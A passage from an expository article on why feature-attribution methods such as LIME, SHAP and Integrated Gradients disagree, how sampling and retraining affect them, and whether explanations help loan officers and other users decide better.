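| Explanation B | +6 | +5 | +1 | +3 | −2 |

Ranks depend on absolute size. Four of the measures look only at the top k features, and k is 4 here.

| Measure | Definition | A against B |
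|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 0.75 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same rank | 0.5 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same rank and with the same sign | 0.25 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings of a chosen set of features | 0.7 |
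| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the chosen set that both explanations put in the same order | 0.8 |

An agreement score means little unless it is compared with the score for random rankings. With seven features and k = 5, any two top-five lists share at least three features, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6. Two random rankings would average 0.71 on feature agreement but only 0.14 on rank agreement.

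Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They used two tabular datasets, COMPAS, which has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit, which has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees on each dataset. They also explained the predictions of a recurrent network that sorts news sentences by topic and of an image classifier, ResNet-18.

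For the COMPAS network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on some defendants. The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly, as did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but the two groups agreed poorly with each other. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, partly because its 20 features allow many more rankings than the seven in COMPAS.

On the news sentences, rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Random rankings of a typical 44-word text would score about 0.02. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Sarpong and Commey summarise the study as finding median rank correlations below 0.5, which leaves out how much the result depends on the methods and features compared.

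In a second study, 25 people from universities and industry each looked at five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network. They thought 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed, but the researchers had picked pairs with varying levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how common disagreement is. When participants saw a conflict, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. The most common reasons for their choices were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%) and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

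It is risky for an auditor to judge explanations by intuition. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and suspected biased data. An auditor who rejected that explanation as implausible could miss a model that does use race.

Nineteen participants also described their own work, and 14 of them had encountered disagreements between explanations in it. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules, such as choosing a favourite algorithm, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two suggested measuring something like faithfulness. The paper's widely quoted figure of 86%, for people who used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

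The study was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. A separate group, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), found similar disagreement in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, where they applied the six measures to networks trained on three other tabular datasets. On Californian house prices, the gradient and Integrated Gradients put 87% of feature pairs in the same order, while SmoothGrad and LIME did so for 56%. Random rankings would average 50%. The 2026 papers discussed below start from the original result and do not repeat the experiment.

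### Running the same method again

Many methods estimate an average from random samples, so their output varies between runs. Suppose we estimate the Shapley values of x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at (2, 1) by drawing random orders of the features. The two possible orders are equally likely, and they give contributions of (2, 3) and (4, 1). The Shapley values are the average, (3, 2), but with only ten draws there is about a 5% chance that feature 2 gets the larger estimate. With 100 draws, the chance is less than one in a million.

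In general, if single samples have a standard deviation of s, the average of n independent samples has a standard error of

s / √n

so halving the error takes four times as many samples. The engineer can run the method ten times with different random seeds and look at the difference between the two features in each run. If its sign changes, the samples are too few to rank them.

Kernel SHAP draws random sets of features. By default, the SHAP software uses 2d + 2,048 sets for d features. This covers every possible set when there are up to 11 features, but only about 2,100 of roughly a million when there are 20. For each set, marginal removal runs the model once per background case, which is a record whose values replace those of the absent features. With 100 background cases, one explanation of a 20-feature model takes about 209,000 runs.

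The choice of background cases also adds error. *The Attribution Impossibility*, the 2026 preprint on correlated features, measured this for one neural network that classifies breast tumours from 30 features. The preprint computed Kernel SHAP 20 times with different background cases and counted the pairs of features that changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. This happened to 11% of pairs with 50 background cases and 4% with 200. When the preprint instead compared 20 separately trained networks, the figure was 87%.

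LIME's software draws 5,000 altered inputs by default for tables and text and 1,000 for images. These numbers can be misleading because LIME weights its samples unequally. If the weights are w, the samples carry roughly as much information as

(Σw)² / Σw²

equally weighted ones. Suppose an image has 20 patches, LIME keeps each with probability 1/2, and every removed patch halves the weight. Then 1,000 samples are worth only about 120. If every removed patch cuts the weight to a tenth, a few images carry nearly all the weight, and the attributions can change greatly from run to run.

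Integrated Gradients with a fixed reference input has no random error, so rerunning it returns the same numbers even when they are wrong. To check for error, the engineer has to change the number of steps instead. The error also depends on where in each step the software takes the gradient. In the two-feature model, taking it at the end of each step leaves a small error, but taking it at the midpoint gives exactly (3, 2) with any number of steps, because the derivatives change linearly along the path. Networks whose gradients change abruptly along the path need more steps.

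Sampling is unnecessary for some models. Shapley values for a sum of trees are the sums of the values for each tree, and each leaf depends only on the features along the path that leads to it. Tree SHAP uses this to compute exact values in a time proportional to

number of trees × leaves per tree × depth²

The calculation takes about 2.3 million steps for 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, regardless of how many features the table has. The version with marginal removal takes longer as the number of background cases grows. The result is exact only for the chosen removal rule and background cases, so two exact calculations can differ if they use different ones.

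Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing or used far more samples than earlier work recommends. Sampling error therefore probably explains little of the disagreement they found.

### Checking whether the methods answer the same question

Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only when the methods share a value function, a reference input, a path and a distribution of altered inputs. The first step in their protocol is to check whether both methods explain the same output and the same features.

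One of Krishna's interviewees had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another. The explanations may really conflict, but the same difference would appear if one program explained the probability of refusal and the other explained the probability of approval, because switching between the two reverses the sign of every attribution.

Two explanations can also disagree because they use different features. One program may score "region" as a single feature while another splits it into ten yes-or-no columns, none of which looks important alone. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME when numerical features are grouped into ranges. If the bank groups incomes into bands of £10,000, a rise from £31,000 to £32,000 no longer counts as a change. For images, the engineer should add up the pixel attributions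 within each patch before comparing them with LIME's patch scores.

Once both explanations cover the same output and features, an analyst can try to convert one into the other. For example, the linear model 2x₁ + 3x₂ has gradient (2, 3) at the point (2, 1). Multiplying each component of the gradient by that feature's difference from a reference value of zero gives (4, 3), which is the Integrated Gradients result, so the disagreement is not due to an error in either method.

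This multiplication also explains why the methods split into two groups on COMPAS, since gradient times input and Integrated Gradients include it and the gradient and SmoothGrad do not. Krishna and colleagues found the same split in every model where the comparison was possible, including logistic regression, whose weights describe the model completely. Much of the disagreement on tabular data can therefore arise without any method being wrong.

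They suggest that disagreement may grow with model complexity because the true explanation of a complex model is harder for a method to find. A simpler reason is that the methods calculate different quantities, and these differ more in a complex model. In a strongly curved model, the slope at the input can differ greatly from the average slope along the path from the reference to the input, even when both are calculated exactly.

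The engineer should then give both methods the same reference input and removal rule, and a similar neighbourhood. For example, widening LIME's kernel can make its attributions agree with the Shapley values, as it did in the two-feature model. Any remaining disagreement may come from how the methods divide interactions. If she can't trace the disagreement to a stated choice, she should suspect a bug and test both programs on a linear model.

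### Retraining the model

Retraining can't cause two explanations of the same model to differ, but it shows whether a ranking describes only this model or most models the bank could have trained on the same data. It also explains why the ranking may change after a routine update even if the accuracy doesn't.

Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.98. One training run produces the model 1.1x₁ + 0.9x₂, and another produces 0.9x₁ + 1.1x₂. Their predictions typically differ by 0.04, or about 2% of the output's standard deviation, so the models would be hard to tell apart on a test set. At (1, 1), SHAP with marginal removal gives (1.1, 0.9) for the first model and (0.9, 1.1) for the second, so the top feature changes. Conditional removal gives (1.002, 0.998) and (0.998, 1.002). The ranking still reverses, but the values are so close that the reversal hardly matters, which is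 a good reason to report values along with ranks.

The type of model can matter as much as the random seed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to models whose predictions agree and attributes much of the disagreement between their explanations to the class of model. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a 2021 study of chest X-rays that found saliency maps consistently hard to reproduce across two network architectures.

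### The claim that no ranking is faithful, stable and complete

*The Attribution Impossibility*, dated May 2026, turns this instability into a theorem. It concerns global importance, such as a feature's average absolute SHAP value over a dataset, and defines three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j is more important in that model.
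- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.

The preprint assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some trained model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second. It calls this the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

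The proof is by contradiction. For two such features, j and k, a complete ranking must put one above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking keeps that order for every model. But in some model k is more important, so a ranking faithful to that model must put k above j.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion adds little to its premise. The preprint shows that the premise holds when the features play symmetrical roles in the data and the training procedure is random and treats them alike. Correlation alone is not enough. In 50 boosted-tree models of the breast tumour data, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a coin flip. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 changed places only 2% of the time, because one feature was clearly more important. In loan data from Lending Club, no correlated pair was unstable,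 even though correlations reached 0.86.

Randomness is necessary too. When the authors turned off the random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 models gave identical rankings. In the main tumour experiment, each seed also changed the split between training and test data, and 37% of feature pairs were unstable. When the data stayed fixed, only 23% were.

The preprint also reports a survey of 77 public datasets, with 20 models trained on each. In 68% of the datasets, at least three of the 20 models ranked some pair of correlated features in the opposite order from the rest. This doesn't support the preprint's opening claim that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets, because the unstable pair can be anywhere in the ranking. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that could be unstable. Such a pair appeared in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of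 the others.

The title page lists three independent researchers and no journal or conference, so there is no sign of peer review. The researchers did check their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, and fixed two contradictions it found in their original assumptions. This shows that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real training. For example, one formula predicts that at a correlation of 0.9, boosted trees will split on the dominant feature 5.3 times as often as on its partner, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5. The impossibility theorem doesn't use that formula.

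The theorem matters when a scientist treats the top feature as a discovery about the data, or when an auditor draws conclusions about every model a bank might train. It doesn't affect explanations of one fixed model. An applicant refused a loan on the basis of this year's model needs an explanation that is faithful to that model, whether or not next year's model would rank the features the same way.

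### Averaging over retrained models

The preprint proposes giving up completeness. Its method, DASH, trains M models with different seeds, computes each feature's importance in every model, and averages:

φ̄ⱼ = (1/M) · Σₘ φⱼ(fₘ)

Features with symmetrical roles have the same expected average, so the user should report them as tied. Averages over a finite number of models will rarely be exactly equal, so the preprint treats the order of two features as unreliable if their average difference is less than 1.96 times its standard error.

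The number of models depends on how the typical difference Δ compares with its standard deviation σ across models. Keeping the chance of a wrong order below 5% takes about

M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ²

models. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the two measures of tumour size, Δ was only about 0.15σ, which requires about 120.

In the preprint's results on simulated data, using 25 models reduced the rate of reversals from 16–19% to 3–4%. For the two measures of tumour size, the rate fell from 45% with one model to 30% with 25. Both results are less favourable than the figure given in the preprint's summary, which is below 1% with 25 models. The reported rate of 0% with 50 models is weak evidence because the experiment had only 50 models, so every group of 50 was presumably the same.

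Averaging explanations over many models shows what models of this kind usually rely on, which is more useful to a scientist than to a loan applicant. In the preprint's simulation of 6,602 refused loan applications, 43% of applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. The preprint recommends giving applicants the averaged reason because it is stable. But if the deployed model relied on salary and the average favours bonuses, the letter would give the wrong reason for the refusal. The bank could instead explain the deployed model's decision and add that salary and bonuses are close substitutes whose order might change after retraining. For debugging a deployed model, the preprint itself suggests using single-model values, accompanied by a warning.

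### Combining methods or training them to agree

Another proposal is to average the explanations that different methods give. Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez (2023), in *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, tested six ways of doing this on five types of model and four artificial datasets. Each dataset had 20 to 75 features, of which three or four determined the output. A consensus succeeded if it ranked those three or four features in the top five. Averaging the ranks succeeded in two of 20 tests, and the harmonic mean always failed.

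Their own formula did best. It rescales each method's attributions to run from 0 to 1, then multiplies them by a weight for the model's accuracy,

4(AUC² − AUC) + 1 = (2 · AUC − 1)²

and by a similar weight for how confident the model was in each prediction. An AUC of 0.95 gives a weight of 0.81, and an AUC of 0.6 gives 0.04. The accuracy weight can't change the order of features within one model, because it multiplies all of them equally, so any improvement there must come from the rest of the formula. The rescaling also needs care. As written, it turns attributions of (−5, 0, 5) into (0, 0.5, 1), so a strong negative feature looks irrelevant unless the user takes absolute values first.

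The test also rewards explanations for finding the features in the rule that generated the data, whether or not the model used them. If an inaccurate model relies on noise, a faithful explanation should show the noise, but it would fail this test.

Averaging explanations is sound when they estimate the same quantity with independent errors, as repeated runs of Kernel SHAP do. Otherwise, it can lose information. In the two-feature model, averaging the gradient, (2, 3), with Integrated Gradients, (3, 2), gives (2.5, 2.5), which describes neither how the model responds to a small change nor how its output divides between the features. The average also depends on which methods we include. Adding two more methods similar to Integrated Gradients would rank feature 1 above feature 2.

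Schwarzschild and colleagues change the model instead. While training a network, they add a penalty when its gradient and its Integrated Gradients attributions correlate poorly. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy. With λ = 0.5, the share of feature pairs that the two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96% on the house price data. The penalty didn't use SmoothGrad or LIME, but agreement between them also rose, from 56% to 79%. On another dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

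Schwarzschild and colleagues also added random features to the data to check whether the explanations had become meaningless. On records of electricity prices, LIME put a random feature in its top five for 11.8% of inputs after ordinary training and 9.1% after training with the penalty. This rules out one trivial way of reaching agreement, but it doesn't show that the explanations are faithful. The researchers note that they have no true attributions to compare with.

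The penalty made the networks closer to linear, but making them more linear in another way did not improve agreement, possibly because the gradient and Integrated Gradients can rank features differently even in a linear model, as they did for 2x₁ + 3x₂. A network could also reduce the penalty by relying heavily on a few features, which both methods would then rank first. A bank might accept such a model because it is easier to explain, but building a different model can't resolve a dispute about one already in use.

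Even perfect agreement between methods doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. For example, four methods all gave x an attribution of 0 for the model sin(πx) at x = 1. It would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores x, and running it once at x = 0.5 would show this, because the output is 1 there and 0 at x = 1.

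## Testing whether an explanation helps the person who uses it

A loan officer can read a perfectly faithful explanation and decide no better than without it. The explanation may address a different question from hers, as in the impossibility theorem for end tasks. It may also be correct but too coarse to act on, or she may misread it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 experiment in which participants saw the coefficients of a linear model of house prices. The coefficients describe such a model completely, so the explanation was faithful, but participants still struggled to identify the model's mistakes.

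Developers rarely test whether an explanation helps the person who uses it. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 practitioners, of whom only four had run a user study and fifteen had found it difficult to explain their results to end users. Most believed that explanations had helped, but people can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Comparing people with and without the explanation

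A fair test measures how well people do the end task. The bank could randomly divide its loan officers into three groups that decide the same applications with no help, with the model's prediction, or with the prediction and its explanation. The prediction-only group is essential because the prediction alone may account for most of the benefit.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people worked on a difficult task in three stages. They got 37.0% right unaided, 49.8% after seeing the model's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. If the study had skipped the middle stage, the explanation would have seemed to add almost 12 percentage points to accuracy. The explanation always came last, so some of the added confidence may have come from spending longer on the task. The published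 test statistics also imply that the study had only about 27 participants.

A fourth group could see something simpler, such as similar past applications. In a large 2021 study of image tasks, attribution maps helped people no more than the most similar training images did.

### Following the model when it is wrong

A single accuracy figure can hide two opposite effects. Suppose the model is right in a fraction a of cases, and people follow its correct advice at a rate c and override its wrong advice at a rate w. The share of cases in which they treat the advice appropriately is

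a · c + (1 − a) · w

An explanation that makes people follow all advice more often raises c but lowers w. Researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gave people advice that was right 75% of the time. The simplest condition showed one overall recommendation, and the richest added separate advice for each type of data and an explanation in ordinary language.

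| What people saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Appropriate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall recommendation | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Recommendation, separate advice and explanation | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The overall score improved because people followed the model more often, although they became worse at catching its errors. At these rates, the richer display would lower the overall score if the model were right less than about 47% of the time. Always following the model would have scored 75%, higher than either group. The explanation accounts for only part of the improvement, since adding it without the separate advice raised the overall score from 61.8% to 63.9%.

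Measures of reliance can also mislead if they count cases where the person would have agreed with the model anyway. Suppose a model gives correct advice on 80 applications, and an officer would have made the same decision on 60 of them without it. If the advice changes her mind on 10 of the other 20, she agrees with it 70 times out of 80, but she accepted it in only half of the cases where she would have decided differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore calculates acceptance rates only from cases where the person's first answer differed from the model's. For studies that did not record first answers, the paper estimates them from a control group that received no advice.

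### The average effect on decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks from 27 articles. People who received a prediction and an explanation outperformed unaided people by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but they outperformed people who received only the prediction by just 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a normal distribution, an advantage of 0.09 means that a random person given both would outscore a random person given only the prediction about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

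Even this small advantage may be an overestimate. It was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. A 2022 meta-analysis of nine articles had reported a positive overall effect. Haag's results, from three times as many articles, suggest that most of the benefit comes from the prediction.

Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples. For someone who wants to improve decisions, the choice between these types may matter less than whether an explanation is needed at all. Removing five of the 68 comparisons eliminated most of the variation between studies, so the small effect was fairly consistent.

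An average can still hide differences between users. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the model was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of single predictions reduced over-reliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking but increased it among people who do. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall performance at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. It also reports over-reliance in some studies, particularly when explanations seemed highly reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

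### A study in which explanations helped

Genc, Ahsen and colleagues found a clearer benefit in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports* (2025). In 2019 they asked 4,302 online workers whether a sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. They randomly assigned each worker to see no prediction, a prediction, or a prediction with the words that most influenced it. For a sentence describing a clear ear canal and a normal eardrum, the explanation listed "normal" and "clear".

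Each worker judged one sentence, and the researchers took the majority answer of three workers. Adding the explanation to the prediction multiplied the odds of a correct majority answer by about 1.5. The benefit was clearest for sentences that unaided workers had got wrong and the model had got right. For those sentences, the majority was correct 88.9% of the time with the explanation and 76.4% without it.

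Genc and colleagues conclude that explanations help more when a person's first judgement about a sentence is wrong. The estimated effect was larger for those sentences, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

Several features of the task probably made the explanations useful, although the experiment didn't vary them. The workers could check the listed words against a short sentence. They also knew enough to judge the evidence, since the unaided majority was right on 82% of the sentences. In the three-stage study, unaided people were right only 37% of the time. The radiology model was also linear in its words and word pairs, so its weights showed directly what it used. Loan officers might likewise benefit more from a list of three entries they can verify in an application than from a chart of 200 features.

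### Finding a fault nobody suspects

An engineer who inspects a model before release has a different end task, which is to notice that something is wrong. Early demonstrations were encouraging. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But Adebayo and colleagues point out that such successes often involved a fault the researchers already knew about or suspected.

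They therefore trained classifiers with known faults, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding this signal to images it had placed in other classes moved more than 85% of them into the signal's class, and as sound if the figure was below 10%.

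They first compared the attribution maps by computer, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. For hand X-rays with a tag, the faulty model's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. But the sound model's maps scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal map, so a highlighted tag could easily be a false alarm. For the blurred background, the faulty model's maps scored at most 0.21.

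An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may inspect only X-rays without one. On these, the sound and faulty models' maps had a similarity of 0.75 for guided backpropagation, but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat scores below 0.4 as weak similarity, so the fault may have left some trace in these three methods' maps. But two sound models trained separately might also produce different maps, and an engineer with only one model has nothing to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative conclusion, arguing that some methods may be able to detect unknown signals, and proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do so.

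Adebayo and colleagues then ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants saw a dog breed classifier's predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, or scores from TCAV. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example images. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

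| Shown to participants | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group conclusively rejected the faulty model, and only when warned. The medians could be read more favourably, because unwarned users of SmoothGrad and TCAV rated the faulty model 3, one point below the sound one, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. The influential training images lowered the rating of the sound model as well as the faulty one, so they seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

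Adebayo and colleagues advise people who use an attribution map to confirm a suspected signal to choose images that contain the signal and explain the class associated with it. But an engineer who already suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can test this directly by pasting the tag onto other images, as the researchers did to establish that their models were faulty. Explanations would be more valuable if they suggested what to test, but they performed worst at this in the experiment.

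### Predicting what the model will do

Some users need to anticipate the model's output. A broker, for example, may want to know which applications the bank will refuse. To test whether an explanation helps with this, a researcher can show people some of the model's predictions with explanations, then give them new inputs and ask what the model will output. A comparison group sees the same predictions without explanations.

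How much an explanation helps a user should depend on its type. For the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at (2, 1), the gradient is (2, 3). If x₂ rises from 1 to 1.1, a user who relies on the gradient correctly predicts an output of 5.3. Integrated Gradients gives feature 2 an attribution of 2, and a user who mistakes this for the effect of one more unit predicts 5.2. Both explanations are correct, but only the gradient suits the task of predicting how the output changes.

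Evidence from real tasks is less encouraging. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its output on new images. Haag's meta-analysis offers no newer evidence on this result because it excluded 15 articles in which participants had to predict the model's output.

### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

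The bank could avoid some of these problems by choosing a model simple enough to read. Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that high-stakes decisions should rely on such models. An explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, but with an interpretable model the loan officer can see the actual calculation.

The case for using a simple model is strongest for tabular data, where it may lose little accuracy. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) reached 76% accuracy on the German Credit data with boosted trees and 74% with logistic regression. A bank that uses the more complex model should be able to say why the extra accuracy justifies the complexity.

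Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, agree that interpretable models are preferable where feasible. But they note that many current models, including large language models, have no known equivalent that is interpretable by design, so post hoc methods are often the only tools available. This is a good reason to develop explanations for a language model that summarises applicants' letters, but it doesn't justify using such a model to score a table of 20 features.

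Interpretable models need user tests too, as the house-price experiment shows.

### Explanations between opposed parties

In the cases so far, the person providing the explanation has wanted it to help the person using it. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may want to use the explanation to challenge the decision, but the bank may prefer an explanation that gives her no grounds to do so. Bordt and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations can't settle such disputes, because the bank can choose among many plausible explanations and no accepted standard identifies the correct one.

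The choice of reference data alone can change the main reason given for a refusal. Suppose a bank calculates an applicant's score as 2 · income − 6 · g, where g is 1 for members of one social group and 0 for everyone else. The applicant belongs to that group and has an income of 1, while the average income is 2 both inside and outside the group. If the bank compares her with her own group, SHAP with marginal removal gives income −2 and group membership 0. If it compares her with all customers, half of whom belong to the group, income still gets −2 but group membership gets −3. Both calculations are correct, but the first doesn't show the penalty for belonging to the group.

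Counterfactuals give whoever provides the explanation a similar freedom to choose. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit data. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that a higher income would have changed the decision and leave out an equally valid counterfactual that would suggest discrimination.

A regulator could prescribe the method, its settings and the reference data, but the bank would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on diabetes data. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP attributions could differ considerably, even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. An outsider would find it hard to argue that the bank should have picked the other model.

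An external examiner has to query the bank's model just to check that the explanations relate to it. Bordt and colleagues argue that once she can query the model, the explanations are useless and she should test the model directly. For example, she could compare approval rates between groups on data she has selected. "Useless" may be slightly too strong, since attributions can point to combinations of features that random queries would take a long time to find. But the examiner can compute those attributions herself, with a method and reference data that the bank did not choose.

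Bordt and colleagues limit their criticism to situations where the parties have opposed interests. They still see a role for post hoc explanations in debugging and scientific discovery, where the people who choose the method have no reason to hide what it finds.
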